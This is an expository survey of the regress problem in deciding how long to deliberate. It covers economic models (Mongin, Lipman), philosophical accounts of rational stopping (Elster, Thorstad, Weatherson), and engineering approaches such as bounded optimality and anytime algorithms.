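The example also shows why this result is weaker than it sounds. At every level of reasoning, the firm hires 20 workers at the low wage and 10 at the high wage, and only the rule behind the hiring changes. Each time, the firm moves its response to the wage up to a level whose cost it has not yet counted.

Other costs can also change how many workers the firm hires. If "always hire 20" costs 40, "always hire 10" costs 3 and a rule with two outputs costs 41, the firm will hire 10 workers even at the low wage, because 70 − 3 is more than 100 − 40. But this example requires a further assumption about how much different constant rules cost, which isn't necessary for the proof.

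Mongin's test is also strict, because it requires the rules to stop changing. With the first set of costs, suppose that using a constant rule costs 3 at the first level and half the previous amount at each level after that. Even if the firm counts the costs of every level, they total less than 6, so its net profit at the low wage stays above 94. The rules still don't converge, because a constant rule remains slightly cheaper than its rivals at each level. If constant rules cost 3 at every level instead, the total would exceed the whole profit of 100 by the 34th level. Mongin mentions convergence in payoffs as another possible test, but finds it less plausible. But for an agent that cares about its results, whether the total cost stays small or exceeds the profit matters more than whether the rules are still changing.

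Mongin points out that the model is also special because the wage affects both the firm's profits and the cost of calculation at every level. This would be true if the same programmers did all the work, or if each level needed its own specialists whose wages stayed in fixed proportion to each other. If the wage did not affect all the costs at once, Mongin writes, the regress would completely change in character. The regress would stop if, from some level on, rules cost nothing to use, since the next level would then just confirm the rule below.

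### Rules that stop by design

Mongin uses the model to argue that optimizing is sometimes irrational. He calls a use of a principle reflectively coherent if the agent reaches the same conclusion whether it applies the principle only to outside circumstances or also to its own use of the principle. The firm's optimizing fails this test because the firm drops r₁* once it optimizes its use of r₁*. Mongin compares this to an ethical rule against means that undermine their own end, such as killing the intolerant to impose tolerance.

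A defender of optimization could reply that satisficing is no better off, because every way of deciding leads to a regress. Mongin answers with a routine that optimizes up to some level and, at every level above that, repeats the recommendation of the level below. Its regress converges because the recommendation stays the same above that level. *Defeasible Decisions* (2013) gives a similar answer to what it calls Hamlet's problem, in which stopping one line of reasoning at the best moment seems to require another line of reasoning that the agent must also stop. It proposes accepting a suboptimal choice at the highest level, because the agent will soon revise its analysis anyway.

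Mongin concedes that such routines may be grossly inefficient. A shopkeeper who always keeps last year's price also has a regress that converges, but she loses €400 a year. Convergence alone therefore can't make it rational to stop, and philosophers have proposed other accounts of what does.

Another objection is that people can reason through only a few levels, so nobody can tell whether the regress would converge. Mongin replies that infinitely many steps can fit into a finite time if they get shorter quickly enough, just as half a second, a quarter of a second, an eighth and so on add up to one second. This reply doesn't apply to actual brains or computers, whose steps cannot get shorter without limit. His second reply, aimed at the economist who builds the model, does not depend on how fast anyone thinks.

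Mongin says that the result is an argument, not an impossibility theorem, and that it works only if the burden of proof falls on those who defend optimization.

### Adding every way to resolve a doubt

Lipman reached a more hopeful conclusion in 1991. In his example, an agent can take $100 or a gamble on whether a 500-digit number is prime. The agent keeps gaining new options for resolving doubts, and each option raises new doubts. Lipman asked whether this expansion ever ends.

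Lipman starts from the agent's view of the situation. An agent that doesn't know whether a number is prime treats both answers as possible, although one contradicts arithmetic. Philosophers call such contradictory states impossible possible worlds. A computation's output depends on the state, so seeing the output lets the agent rule some states out.

Let D₀ contain the two basic actions, taking the $100 and taking the gamble. Let S₀ be the set of states that describe the agent's doubts about them. A decision procedure either picks an action or runs a computation, and it makes the same choice again after seeing each output. D₁ contains every procedure that uses computations about S₀, such as "test the number, and take the gamble if it isn't prime". It also contains the basic actions, as procedures with no computation.

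The agent may not know how long the test takes, so Lipman adds another set of states, S₁, for doubts about the procedures in D₁. The agent can then do further computations, such as looking up the test's running time, which give a larger set of procedures, D₂. The agent may have doubts about those too, so the construction continues with S₂, D₃ and so on.

*Bounded rationality for relaxing best response and mutual consistency* (2021), a paper on game theory, describes the same process as a repeated choice between accepting the present result and computing further. In that paper's own model, the chain ends because the player runs out of processing resources. Lipman wanted to know whether it can end without such a limit. He looked for a set of options O that satisfies:

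O = D(U(O))

U(O) is all the uncertainty the agent has about the options in O, and D(U(O)) is all the options it has when it faces that uncertainty. The set O is a fixed point if D(U(O)) = O, which means O already contains every way the agent could resolve its uncertainty about anything in O.

Lipman shows that the set of all procedures that appear somewhere in D₀, D₁, D₂ and so on is usually too small to be a fixed point. For example, one procedure runs a computation about S₀, then one about doubts that first appear in S₁, then one about doubts that first appear in S₂, and so on without end. Each computation belongs to some level, but the whole procedure draws on every level, so it doesn't appear at any of them. A fixed point would still have to include it, because it is a way of resolving the agent's doubts.

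Limiting the number of steps does not always help. Suppose the first computation can output any whole number, and the agent then runs a computation from the level with that number. This procedure has only two steps, but no single level contains it either.

The sequence reaches a fixed point under three assumptions. Each procedure has a maximum number of steps, each computation has a finite number of possible outputs, and each computation addresses doubts from a finite number of levels. Any procedure then includes only finitely many computations, so there is a highest level among those it draws on, and the procedure appears in the next set of options. Lipman finds a limit on steps artificial for many problems, because there is usually time for one more computation. But a digital computer with a deadline meets at least the first two assumptions.

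### Levels beyond the finite ones

To avoid these assumptions, Lipman continues the sequence past the finite levels, using ordinals, which extend the whole numbers. The first level after all the finite ones is ω (omega), and D_ω collects every procedure from the finite levels. Level ω + 1 adds procedures that draw on all the finite levels at once, including the two that were missing before. The agent has new doubts about these procedures, so the construction continues to ω + 2 and beyond. It later reaches other levels that, like ω, have no level immediately below them. These are called limit levels, and each collects every procedure from the levels below it.

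The sequence eventually stops growing because some limit levels are too high for any one procedure to reach. A procedure can reach up to ω by using a computation from level 0, one from level 1, one from level 2 and so on. The list of levels it draws on is countable, meaning that its entries can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. But no countable list of lower levels reaches up to the first uncountable ordinal, because every such list stays below some level lower than that ordinal.

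Suppose each computation has at most countably many possible outputs and deals with doubts from only finitely many levels. Any procedure then draws on countably many levels. If all of these levels are below the first uncountable ordinal, the procedure has already appeared by some level below that ordinal. Nothing new can appear at the ordinal itself, so the set of options there is a fixed point.

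Lipman's general theorem uses the cofinality of a limit level, which is the length of the shortest increasing sequence of lower levels whose limit is that level. Cofinality is countable for ω but uncountable for the first uncountable ordinal. A limit level gives a fixed point if its cofinality exceeds both the number of different histories of computations and outputs that any procedure can generate and a cap on how many levels of doubt one computation can deal with. Lipman proves that the number of histories has an upper bound, and set theory guarantees limit levels with a cofinality greater than any bound, so a fixed point always exists.

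This requires some cap on computations. Without one, the agent could take any set of states and compute whether the true state is in it. Ten states form 1,024 sets, so they would allow 1,024 such computations and at least as many procedures. Georg Cantor proved that every collection, even an infinite one, has more subsets than members. There would therefore always be more procedures than states, and adding states would only add more procedures. Lipman concludes that the states could not then capture all the agent's doubts about its procedures. He considers the cap a mild restriction because it can be a very large infinite number.

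### Why the two results differ

The two results are compatible, even though Mongin's regress does not converge and Lipman's does. Mongin tracks the best rule from level to level, while Lipman tracks the set of available options. Mongin also requires the sequence to settle at a finite level. Lipman's sequence does not do this either, because every finite level adds new procedures, and he obtains a fixed point only beyond all the finite levels.

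They also disagree about what takes effort. For Mongin, finding the best rule is a calculation that the firm must pay programmers to do. Lipman's agent considers how much effort each procedure would take to run, as far as it perceives this, but then picks the procedure that looks best without further effort. A more careful comparison of the procedures would be another procedure in the set, and the agent would again have to judge at a glance whether to run it.

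Lipman calls these first impressions "gut-level" preferences and treats them as given, so the agent's reasoning starts from something it has not worked out. This is close to Johansen's view that a decision must at some point rest on intuition. An agent can avoid Mongin's regress if its first impressions take no effort, but the regress would return if forming them took calculation.

### Whose regress is it?

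Lipman states that his agent does not think through the infinite sequence. The economist modeling the agent works through it to find out which options the model should include. There are therefore two separate worries about a regress. The agent might never act because it always has another decision to make first, or the economist might contradict themselves by saying that an agent who can't find the best action can still find the best way of deciding.

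People do act, so any regress they face ends somewhere, well or badly. Lipman's theorem concerns the economist's worry. He thinks the economist can only assume that the agent picks what looks best given everything it perceives, including all the ways it could improve its perceptions, because only whim could otherwise explain its choice.

Mongin's second reply to the objection about human limits also concerns an economist who says that people optimize but who cannot define the costs of thinking beyond some level. If people stop optimizing at that level, they may not be optimizing overall, which would contradict the theory. If they go on optimizing at higher levels without being aware of it, the economist has to assume that costs exist at those levels, and the regress returns.

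*Decision Theory without Logical Omniscience* (Lipman, 1999) avoids this dilemma by making no claim about how people reach their choices. Suppose someone can take either $100 or a box. The box is empty if the 10,000th digit of the square root of 2 has a certain value, and otherwise it contains $200. The digit does not have that value, but the person takes the $100. An economist can represent this choice by including an impossible world in which the box is empty. If the person cares only about the average amount of money, the economist must give that world a probability of at least one half. Lipman says that it makes no sense to ask how the person did this calculation, because it is only the economist's way of representing whatever the person did. But for the same reason, Savage's bettor can't use this approach to decide how much work to put into computing a digit of pi.

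*Cost-Benefit Analysis in Reasoning* (Alaoui and Penta, 2022) identifies the basic properties that must hold before an economist can represent a person's decision to stop thinking as a comparison of costs and benefits.

Ortega, Braun and colleagues (2015), in *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, separate the agent from the observer in another way. They conclude from the regress that no agent can fully account for its own resources for deliberation. The agent in their model ignores the cost of deliberation and tries to maximize utility. It improves its answer step by step until it unexpectedly runs out of resources and has to act on its current answer. To an outside observer, it seems to have weighed utility against the cost of deliberation.

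This agent avoids the regress because it never decides when to stop. But this explanation doesn't cover agents that do decide, such as Russell's Othello program. Ortega and colleagues accept that agents can use metareasoning, and object only to treating it as a full solution to the problem of limited resources.

### What the fixed point leaves open

Lipman's agent can choose the best procedure it perceives and still choose badly. Suppose the 500-digit number is prime, but the agent is certain that no number that long is prime. It sees no point in testing the number, so it takes the gamble and gets nothing. This agent fits the model as well as a careful one does. Lipman acknowledges that perceptions "may be seriously flawed". His main requirement is that adding new options doesn't change how the agent perceives the old ones.

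The theorem also does not show how to reach a good decision with little computation. Lipman proves that a fixed point exists without showing how to construct it, and he takes the agent's perceptions as given instead of deriving them from the facts. An engineer therefore could not use the proof to build an agent that thinks for the right amount of time.

The agent never resolves all its doubts, even when its options include every way of resolving them, because no procedure can resolve the uncertainty about itself. For example, before testing the number, the agent can look up how long the test will take, but when it starts, it won't know for certain how long the lookup will take.

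## What makes it rational to stop deliberating?

People may stop deliberating because they get hungry, the shop closes, or they lose interest, but these reasons don't show whether stopping was a good idea. The philosopher Hanti Lin (2014) takes that to be the real problem in *On the regress problem of deciding how to decide*. In daily life people go through only so many levels of higher-order decisions, and Lin asks what would make it rational to stop there.

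The subtitle of Holly Smith's *Deciding How to Decide* (1991) is a more basic question, "Is There a Regress Problem?" People do act, so the regress doesn't prevent action. But whenever they act, they rely on some way of deciding that they haven't examined, and acting doesn't show that they were right to rely on it.

The philosopher David Thorstad (2022), in *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality*, gives the example of someone deciding how much to save for retirement this year. She can also decide how to work out the amount, how to choose a method for working it out, and so on. Thorstad thinks a solution to this regress has to identify which of these problems she faces and show that it usually has a rational answer. The problem must also be one that someone with limited time and ability could plausibly face.

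### Settling for good enough

Jon Elster argues in *Sour Grapes* (1983) that at some level a person should decide to stop deliberating and act, and that the rational way to do this is to satisfice. As Marcelo Dascal notes in *Rational-choice explanation*, Elster had long criticised models of rationality that rely only on optimality. Still, according to Mongin (1991) in *Rational Choice Theory Considered as Psychology and Moral Philosophy*, Elster normally took the economists' theory as a reference point and departed from it in deliberately limited ways.

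The proposal is attractive because the house seller can't show that three hours is the ideal amount of study without examining her own study habits. She may still be able to see that €285,000 is an acceptable price, and that can seem like enough.

Thorstad agrees with Elster that people must make some decisions without any higher-level deliberation. But he thinks a solution has to argue for this, and that satisficing doesn't do so. Acting without deliberation doesn't guarantee a satisfactory result. Satisficing also involves choices, such as where to set the aspiration level, in what order to look at the options, and how to adjust the level as evidence comes in. People can deliberate about all of these, and often do. If the seller wonders whether €285,000 is the right figure, she faces a higher-order problem again.

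A defender of Elster might reply that the agent can also satisfice when setting her aspiration level, by taking the first figure that seems reasonable. But then she needs a standard for what counts as reasonable, which is another aspiration level. She could instead take the figure from habit, or from what her neighbours got. Habit would then end the regress, rather than satisficing, and whether it was rational to rely on the habit would depend on how good it was. Elster's proposal therefore describes how people stop deliberating without showing that they are right to stop.

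Satisficing could justify stopping if rationality required only a good enough choice. The American philosopher Michael Slote defended a view of this kind in 1984, on which an action is right if its results are good enough, even if another action would have been better. Suppose a shopper is choosing a bottle of vinegar. Any affordable bottle of the right sort will do, and finding the best one might take half an hour. On Slote's view, she can take a decent bottle and leave without having to show that it is the best.

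Thorstad objects that this standard permits too much. Slote imagines a woman who could get more for her house with no extra delay or risk, but asks a lower price because she says it is good enough for her. Thorstad suspects that her choice seems reasonable only because it is hard to imagine a higher price with no drawbacks. If there are none, she is turning down free money, which she could at least give to charity. The vinegar shopper's case differs because getting the better bottle would take her half an hour. A standard that requires the best choice, counting her time, also allows her to stop, so her case gives no reason to lower the standard.

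### Rational methods, irrational actions

Most theorists of bounded rationality follow Simon and count an action as rational if it results from a rational way of deliberating. Thorstad calls this the way of indirection, and it mainly serves to address what he calls the problem of rational irrationality.

He illustrates the problem with someone booking a hotel room for a conference. She wants a room that costs less than $150, is within five miles, has at least three stars and includes breakfast. She looks at rooms one at a time and takes the first that meets all four conditions. This is a sensible method, but it leads her to reject an excellent $100 room with a generous rewards programme because it is six miles away, and to book a barely satisfactory one near the top of her price range. If someone pointed this out, she would probably change her mind. The paradox, which Knight embraced in his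 footnote, is that her method seems rational but her booking doesn't. The way of indirection removes the paradox by counting the booking as rational because the method was.

Theorists have applied the same idea to the regress. If a model like Lipman's or Mongin's identifies a rational procedure at a high enough level, every choice that follows from it is rational because the procedure is. Thorstad doubts that people face the problems these models describe, because the effort of solving each further problem rises quickly while the benefit soon shrinks.

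His main objection, however, is that indirection gives the wrong verdict even with only a few levels. He uses a question from a short test by the psychologist Shane Frederick. Someone buys a bat and a ball for $1.10 in total. The bat is $1.00 more expensive than the ball, and the task is to find the ball's price. Many intelligent people say 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the two together $1.20. The right answer is 5 cents. People seem to go wrong by treating $1.00 as the price of the bat, which turns the question into an easy subtraction.

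Psychologists first thought that people who answer 10 cents are not monitoring their own thinking. Later experiments found that people take longer over such questions, and feel less sure of their answers, than they do with versions that have no tempting wrong answer, so they apparently notice that they might be wrong. It is harder to explain why they don't act on the doubt and do the algebra. Thorstad argues that a person who acted on every doubt would spend too much effort checking answers that were right.

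Suppose someone does 100 quick sums and gets five wrong at first. Each mistake she doesn't catch loses her €10, and checking a sum takes €1 worth of effort. She would lose €50 if she never checked and €100 if she always did. But she strongly doubts 15 of her answers, including four of the five wrong ones. If she checks only those 15, she spends €15 and loses €10 on the mistake she misses, for a total of €25. She only faintly doubts the fifth wrong answer, along with 30 correct ones. Checking all of these would take another €31 worth of effort to save €10, so her best policy is to leave them unchecked, even though this lets one wrong answer through.

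Thorstad wants to say the same about the bat and the ball. The person's metacognition (how she monitors and controls her own thinking) was rational, but the inference it allowed was not, and neither was her belief that the ball costs 10 cents. The way of indirection rules out this combination because it counts everything that results from rational metacognition as rational, including any bet she might make on 10 cents.

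A defender of indirection could reply that a belief can be rational and false, as when a careful weather forecast turns out wrong. But the forecaster lacked information, whereas the person answering the bat-and-ball question had all the information she needed and reasoned badly from it. The objection requires only that a good policy for checking sometimes lets a bad inference through, as any policy short of checking everything will. It doesn't require that everyone who fails the question has good metacognition, which would be hard to establish. Frederick also found that people tend not to make the mistake when the question uses different numbers, which suggests that their checking usually works.

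### A separate verdict for each level

Thorstad's own solution is level separation, which judges actions, deliberation, metacognition and anything higher directly, each by its own results. The standard at every level is to maximize expected utility. Booking a particular hotel room is rational if no other room has higher expected utility. Choosing by satisficing is rational if no other way of choosing has higher expected utility, once the effort of choosing is included. That effort affects the value of the method but not of the room, so a person can rationally choose a method that leads to an irrational booking. Thorstad adds that philosophers should give at least as much attention to whether people decide rationally as to whether they act rationally.

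This last point matters most in Thorstad's example of a poor mother who is busy working out how to pay for food, electricity and her children's education. She takes out a loan without thinking much about its long-term cost, and her family is evicted when she can't repay it. Thorstad argues that she divided her attention rationally but was irrational to take the loan, and that her family could blame her for it. Someone who believes that people should lose their homes only through their own irrational choices would call the eviction fair if they judged her by the loan, but unfair if they judged her by how she divided her attention. Thorstad thinks her use of attention deserves at least as much weight as the loan.

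Level separation also changes the regress. The retirement saver now faces several ordinary problems, such as how much to save, how to work that out, and how closely to monitor her reasoning, instead of one enormous problem that includes every level. Each can have a rational answer without a solution to the whole series.

Thorstad thinks that people face only the first few of these problems, because a person faces a problem only if it has options she can choose as a rational agent. At higher levels, people may be unable to respond to the relevant considerations, or their brains may respond too automatically for this to count as choosing. Thorstad does not rule out the view, held by some Bayesians, that people face the problems at every level.

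Even someone who did face a twelfth-order problem could rationally do nothing about it, because deliberating at that level would probably take too much time and be too unreliable to be worthwhile. If an hour of her time were worth €20, and an hour of deliberation had one chance in a thousand of improving her savings by €1,000, the deliberation would bring in €1 on average. Doing nothing would be the best available option, so she would solve the problem correctly by doing nothing.

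The levels of metareasoning people do face need not take much thought either. Many psychologists and philosophers hold that people control their thinking largely by responding to feelings, such as the sense that an answer came too easily, and don't have to form a theory about their own reasoning first.

One of Thorstad's two reasons for stopping is inability. If the saver can't think at the fifth level, nobody can fault her for not doing so, but this doesn't show that her fourth-level habits are any good. The other reason, that further thought would be worth less than the time and effort it takes, does justify stopping if it is true. This is easy to believe about the twelfth level and much less obvious about the second or third. The shopkeeper who spent a day estimating how long to study her sales could have ended up better or worse off for it. She can use level separation to define a rational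 stopping point, but she still has to find out where hers is.

### Must the stopping point be exactly right?

In *Inquiry Under Bounds*, Thorstad (2024) builds these ideas into a general theory of how people with limited abilities should investigate questions, which he calls the reason-responsive consequentialist view. On this view, a way of inquiring is right if it is the best available given the person's evidence. It is rational if the person is also responding to her reasons for it.

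In Syndicate's *Symposium Introduction*, a discussion of Thorstad's book, the philosopher Z Quanbeck objects that Thorstad's standard for rational inquiry is too demanding. Thorstad wants to show that many apparently biased ways of thinking are rational for people with limited minds. But a shortcut that gives fairly accurate answers for little effort may still not be the best use of a person's time. Someone who reads celebrity gossip, for example, could be finding out how to help others instead. Quanbeck argues that most people are highly irrational inquirers by this standard, and suggests separate standards for whether an inquiry leads to accurate beliefs, serves the person's goals, or improves her life.

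Thorstad replies that a theory can be demanding in two ways. One is that people find it hard to identify the best option. He accepts this, but points out that every maximizing theory has the same difficulty, and that people can often identify good options even when they can't identify the best. The house seller would be €460 ahead after three hours of study and €440 ahead after two. By a strict standard, stopping after two hours is irrational, though it loses her only €20. Thorstad suggests that those who find this too harsh could treat rationality as a matter of degree, so that her choice would be almost fully rational. This seems the better way to judge stopping, since hardly anyone stops at exactly the right moment.

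A theory can also be demanding by requiring large personal sacrifices, and Thorstad thinks separate standards would make this worse. The philosopher Derek Parfit ate cold meals and read philosophy while brushing his teeth. A standard concerned only with knowledge might require everyone to do the same, but Thorstad would rather have a good meal and brush his teeth without reading.

Jeremy Shipley, also writing for Syndicate, points out that in theories like Thorstad's the best action and the best general principle can conflict, so a magistrate can't always choose both. The poor mother has a similar difficulty, since avoiding the bad loan might have taken attention that she was right to give to other things. Shipley leaves open whether this is a flaw, and suggests that it depends on whether a moral theory should resolve human dilemmas or reveal them.

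Shipley also separates the decision to stop inquiring from the right to believe the result. On Simon's approach, a belief is rational if it comes from a rational inquiry. If more evidence isn't worth gathering, the person can stop and believe whatever the evidence so far suggests. Thorstad judges the belief separately from the inquiry, so on his view it can be rational to stop investigating but not to believe the conclusion. Shipley agrees that only evidence can support a belief, but thinks that practical considerations can affect how much evidence is enough. Thorstad replies that his view is compatible with this but doesn't require it.

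### Stopping at the right place without knowing it

A person may stop deliberating at the right point without being able to explain why that point is right. Philosophers disagree about whether this is enough to make stopping rational. Internalists hold that what is rational for a person depends on how things look from her own point of view, while externalists hold that some standards apply to her whether or not she accepts or knows about them. The regress is especially troubling for internalists, because the person can question any reason she has for stopping, and then needs a reason to ignore the question.

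Lin gives an externalist answer based on adaptive rationality, the idea that a simple rule is rational when it suits the environment where a person uses it. For example, a shopper might always buy the brand she recognises. If well-known brands in her town are usually better, this rule serves her well, even if she has never thought about why.

In *Ties*, Brian Weatherson (2024) develops an externalist answer in more detail. Weatherson holds that a rational person follows the best solution to Conlisk's F(P), the problem that includes the resources used to solve the original problem P. She doesn't need to calculate that it is the best, or even follow it for that reason. The next problem, F(F(P)), therefore never arises for her.

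His example is a man called David who is buying chickpeas, milk and eggs at $5 each. David takes the nearest can of chickpeas unless it has a bad dent or a leak. He checks the date on the milk, which is in large print, and opens the egg carton to look for cracks. One of the cans must be very slightly less likely than the others to have gone bad, but finding out which would take more effort than the difference is worth. So David uses a simplified picture of the shop in which all undamaged cans are safe. He knows this isn't strictly true, but that doesn't matter as long as no other picture would serve him better once its complexity is counted against it.

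David treats the eggs differently from the cans, although they cost the same. Suppose one carton in 50 has a crack that makes it worthless, while one can in a million has gone bad. Looking under the lid then takes a couple of seconds and saves David up to 10 cents on average. Examining a can would save him at most a two-thousandth of a cent. Kimball suggests that people occasionally think hard about how hard to think, but according to Weatherson, David would waste a Saturday afternoon if he spent it working all this out. David is rational if he does what he would have decided to do after working it out.

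Weatherson defends following a rule without examining it by arguing that everyone has to do so somewhere. If a person always needed a second rule to tell her how to apply the first, she would need a third to apply the second. But this shows only that people must stop somewhere, and he still has to explain why F(P) is the right place. He rejects Conlisk's reason, that the later problems are too convoluted to bother with. A problem can be awkward to state and still matter a great deal, and F(F(P)) might be harder to solve than P.

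Weatherson's own reason comes from an imaginary case of Conlisk's, in which Martian economists assume that everybody has all the relevant information but limited ability to calculate. Weatherson imagines someone asking the Martians to allow for limited information too. They could object that this leads to a regress, because a person with limited information may not know how much information she has. Human economists would reply that she should do as well as possible given what she actually knows, even if she is unsure exactly what that is. Weatherson thinks the same answer works for limits on calculation. She should do as well as possible given the limits she actually has, and her uncertainty about those limits creates no further problem.

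This is a good reply to the charge that F(P) is an arbitrary place to stop, but only if F(P) is a standard for judging people. Someone in the aisle wondering whether to open the egg carton can't follow the advice to do whatever is in fact best. An externalist can answer that every theory eventually judges people by a standard they might doubt, and that requiring them to accept the standard first would restart the regress.

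Luck is a harder problem. If David checked the eggs and ignored the cans on the toss of a coin, his behaviour would match the best solution, but nobody would credit him with good judgement. Weatherson therefore requires that the match be no accident, but the product of something such as years of shopping and finding the occasional bad egg. Externalism can justify David's stopping point only if his habits do in fact track the best solution.

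### Doubts about the rules themselves

A related regress arises even if thinking takes no effort. In *Normative Uncertainty and Information Value*, Riley Harris (2021) considers people who are unsure which decision rule is correct, which rule to use when they are unsure about that, and so on. They might seem to need infinitely many rules just to decide whether to pick up a five-cent coin from the gutter. Harris answers that every decision is forced, because a person must either decide now or go on deliberating, and advises "when forced, do your best." This corrects the idea that deliberation is a neutral state in which a person can wait until all her doubts are gone. But she still needs some way to judge whether it is better to decide now or continue, and she can doubt that judgement too.

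Trammell (2021) offers a solution to the regress that doesn't require externalism. If a person can measure the value of her options on a numerical scale, and her rules meet certain other conditions, her doubts at higher and higher levels converge on a precise value for each option.

Suppose someone gives equal weight to two rules that assign an option values of 10 and 20. At the next level, she is unsure how to combine these values. She could take the plain average, 15, or be cautious and count the lower value twice, which gives about 13.3. If she has the same doubt about how to combine those two results, she gets about 14.2 or 13.9. The gap shrinks to a sixth of its size each time, and the values approach 14.

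She doesn't have to go on forever to benefit from this. If her only other option is worth 12, she can stop as soon as she has the values 13.3 and 15. Every later value will lie between them, so no further doubt about the rules can change her choice. She can see this without relying on a habit that happens to be good. If the other option is worth exactly 14, no finite number of levels will settle which option is better. But after one more level she can lose at most about 0.2 by choosing wrongly, so she can stop there if another round of thought would lose her more than that.

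## How do engineered reasoners control their own thinking?

David needed years of shopping to learn when to open an egg carton. A programmer can do much of this learning for a program before it makes its first decision. Most engineering answers to the regress similarly move the difficult part of metareasoning earlier, so that whatever metalevel remains takes very little time to run.

### From perfect rationality to the best program

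*Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (Russell and Subramanian, 1995) sets out three definitions of a rational agent that Stuart Russell rejected in arriving at his own. Under the first, perfect rationality, an agent takes the action with the highest expected utility at every moment, but no machine can work out that action fast enough except in trivial settings. Under the second, calculative rationality, an agent eventually returns the action that would have been best when it started thinking. A chess program can meet this second definition and still take 10⁵⁰ times too long to choose a move.

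Metalevel rationality is what Good called Type II rationality. For each decision, the agent runs the sequence of computations that leads to the best result, after accounting for the time and other resources they use. But choosing that sequence is often harder than making the decision itself, and deciding how much computation to spend on that choice leads back to the regress.

Russell and Subramanian avoid this by no longer judging decisions one at a time. Programs generate both actions and computations, and "it is over programs that designers have control." They call a program bounded optimal if no other program that the same machine can run would do better on average in the environments the designer expects. Formally:

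l_opt = argmax V(l, M, **E**), over all programs l in L_M

M is the machine and L_M is the set of programs it can run. **E** is a set of environments, each with a probability. V(l, M, **E**) is the expected utility of everything that happens when program l runs on M in those environments, and argmax returns the program with the highest V.

V depends on what happens in the world, so it reflects every delay, whichever level of the program causes it. In Mongin's firm, the cost of each level's rule appeared only at the next level up. By contrast, a chess program that spends too long choosing which positions to examine loses games on time, which lowers its V. The definition doesn't require a separate metalevel, and the best program contains one only if including it raises V overall.

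Some program always meets this standard, because only finitely many programs can fit in a machine with limited memory. For a computer with eight megabytes, there are 2 to the power of about 67 million possible programs, and at least one of them has the best expected score in tournament chess. Russell and Subramanian admit they don't know which. In the interview *Defining Intelligence*, Russell recommends starting with very restricted machines and environments, where a designer can find the best program for a machine that "can only do a certain amount of computation before the world changes."

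### A mail sorter with forty networks

Russell and Subramanian's example is a machine that reads the postal code on each letter and sends the letter to a bin. It has to finish before the next letter arrives, and the time between letters varies. The designer has a set of decision procedures, each with a known running time and a known quality, meaning the expected reward from acting on its output. The machine runs a fixed sequence of them. When the next letter arrives, it acts on the output of the best procedure it has completed, and if it has completed none, it rejects the letter.

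If the designer knows the deadline, the best program is the single best procedure that finishes in time. If there is no deadline but every second of running time lowers the result's value by a fixed amount, the best program is the single procedure with the highest quality after subtracting that loss. A list of procedures run in order becomes useful when the deadline is uncertain. Suppose a quick procedure has a quality of 0.4 and takes one second, a slow one has a quality of 0.8 and takes five, and the next letter is equally likely to arrive at any moment in the next ten seconds. The slow procedure alone has an expected quality of 0.40, because it finishes before the letter arrives only half the time. The quick one alone has an expected quality of 0.36. Running the quick one and then the slow one raises it to 0.52, because the machine then has at least the quick answer in 90% of cases.

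The designer can compute the best list of procedures in advance. For n procedures that take L seconds in total, this computation grows in proportion to n²L. The sorter itself never decides whether to keep thinking, because it stops when the next letter arrives.

Russell and Subramanian simulated a mail sorter that could choose from forty neural networks, the slower ones reading more accurately. An existing machine used a single network. At six letters a minute, the rate at which both designs did best, the best list of networks performed about 7% better than the best single network without extra computing power. The list also held up better when the time between letters became less predictable.

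### Making up the difference with a faster machine

Few real programs are simple enough for a designer to prove that they are the best possible. Russell and Subramanian therefore define a weaker standard, asymptotic bounded optimality. They take the idea from the theory of algorithms, which ignores constant factors in running time and looks at how that time grows as problems get larger. A program l meets the standard if there are constants k and n₀ such that, for every rival program l′ and every n greater than n₀:

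V*(l, kM, n, **E**) ≥ V*(l′, M, n, **E**)

Here n measures how complex an environment is, kM is a version of the machine that runs k times as fast, and V* is a program's value in the worst environment of complexity n. Once environments are complex enough, program l on the faster machine does at least as well as any rival on the original one. If k is 3, a designer who uses l can make up for any shortfall by buying a computer three times as fast. Meeting the standard would mean little in practice if k were a million.

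Under the weaker standard, a designer can build a good program without knowing how much time it will have. Suppose she has the best programs for deadlines of one second, two seconds, four seconds and so on, doubling each time. She runs them one after another on a machine four times as fast as the original. If the deadline turns out to be five seconds, the programs for one, two, four and eight seconds take 15 seconds in total on the original machine, or 3.75 on the faster one. The agent therefore finishes the eight-second program in time and can do at least as well as the best five-second program on the original machine. This works for any deadline because the next program in the series takes less than twice the deadline, and all the programs up to and including it take less than four times the deadline on the original machine.

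Running a program four times as fast can therefore make up for not knowing the deadline, but only if something interrupts the program. If delay just makes the result less valuable, the program needs another signal to stop. Russell and Subramanian give it an aspiration level, as in Simon's satisficing, and it stops when it finds a solution that meets that level. Somebody has to work out the level beforehand from how much value is lost as time passes.

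### Measuring how fast an answer improves

An anytime algorithm can return an answer whenever it is interrupted, and its answers improve the longer it runs. The computer scientists Thomas Dean and Mark Boddy introduced the term in 1988. For example, a chess program that searches two moves ahead, then three, then four, always has a move ready. Engineers can run such an algorithm on many sample problems and plot the quality of its answers against running time, a curve called its performance profile. The metalevel can then use the profile and the loss caused by delay to find the right stopping time with a short calculation or a table lookup. *Real-Time Robot Deliberation by Compilation and Monitoring of Anytime Algorithms* (Zilberstein, 1994) considers this kind of control for robots, whose performance suffers while they deliberate.

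Horvitz and Breese work through a case in which the quality of the answer after t seconds is 1 − e^(−kt), so that quality rises quickly at first and then levels off toward 1. If k is 0.1, the algorithm closes almost a tenth of the remaining gap every second. When each second of delay costs an amount c, the best time to stop is:

t* = ln(k/c) / k

If c is 0.04, the program should run for 9.16 seconds, and the result is worth 0.23 after subtracting the penalty for delay. If c doubles to 0.08, the program should run for 2.23 seconds, and the result is worth 0.02 after the same subtraction. If c is 0.1 or more, the program should act immediately.

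Some programs can also prepare a problem so that they solve it faster. Horvitz and Breese ask how such a program should divide its time between preparing and solving, which they call the metareasoning-partition problem. They write the total time as:

t = t_e + t_m + t_mm

The program spends t_m planning a solution, t_e executing it, and t_mm deciding how to divide time between the two. If it only has to reach a fixed goal as soon as possible, it should keep planning until one more second of planning saves just one second of execution.

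For example, suppose a program needs 32 seconds to solve a problem without planning, and each second of planning increases its speed by half the original speed. After six seconds of planning, it runs at four times the original speed and needs eight more seconds, for a total of 14. With five or seven seconds of planning, the total is slightly over 14.1 seconds.

The regress would return if calculating the six seconds took a long time. Horvitz and Breese avoid this by choosing models in which a formula gives the answer in the same short time in every case. In the stopping example they set this time, t_mm, at 0.01 seconds. Because t_mm is constant, it doesn't affect the best division of time, so the program has no reason to deliberate about it further. It can still affect whether calculating the division is worthwhile, since a program that needs only a hundredth of a second to solve its problem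 would do better to start at once.

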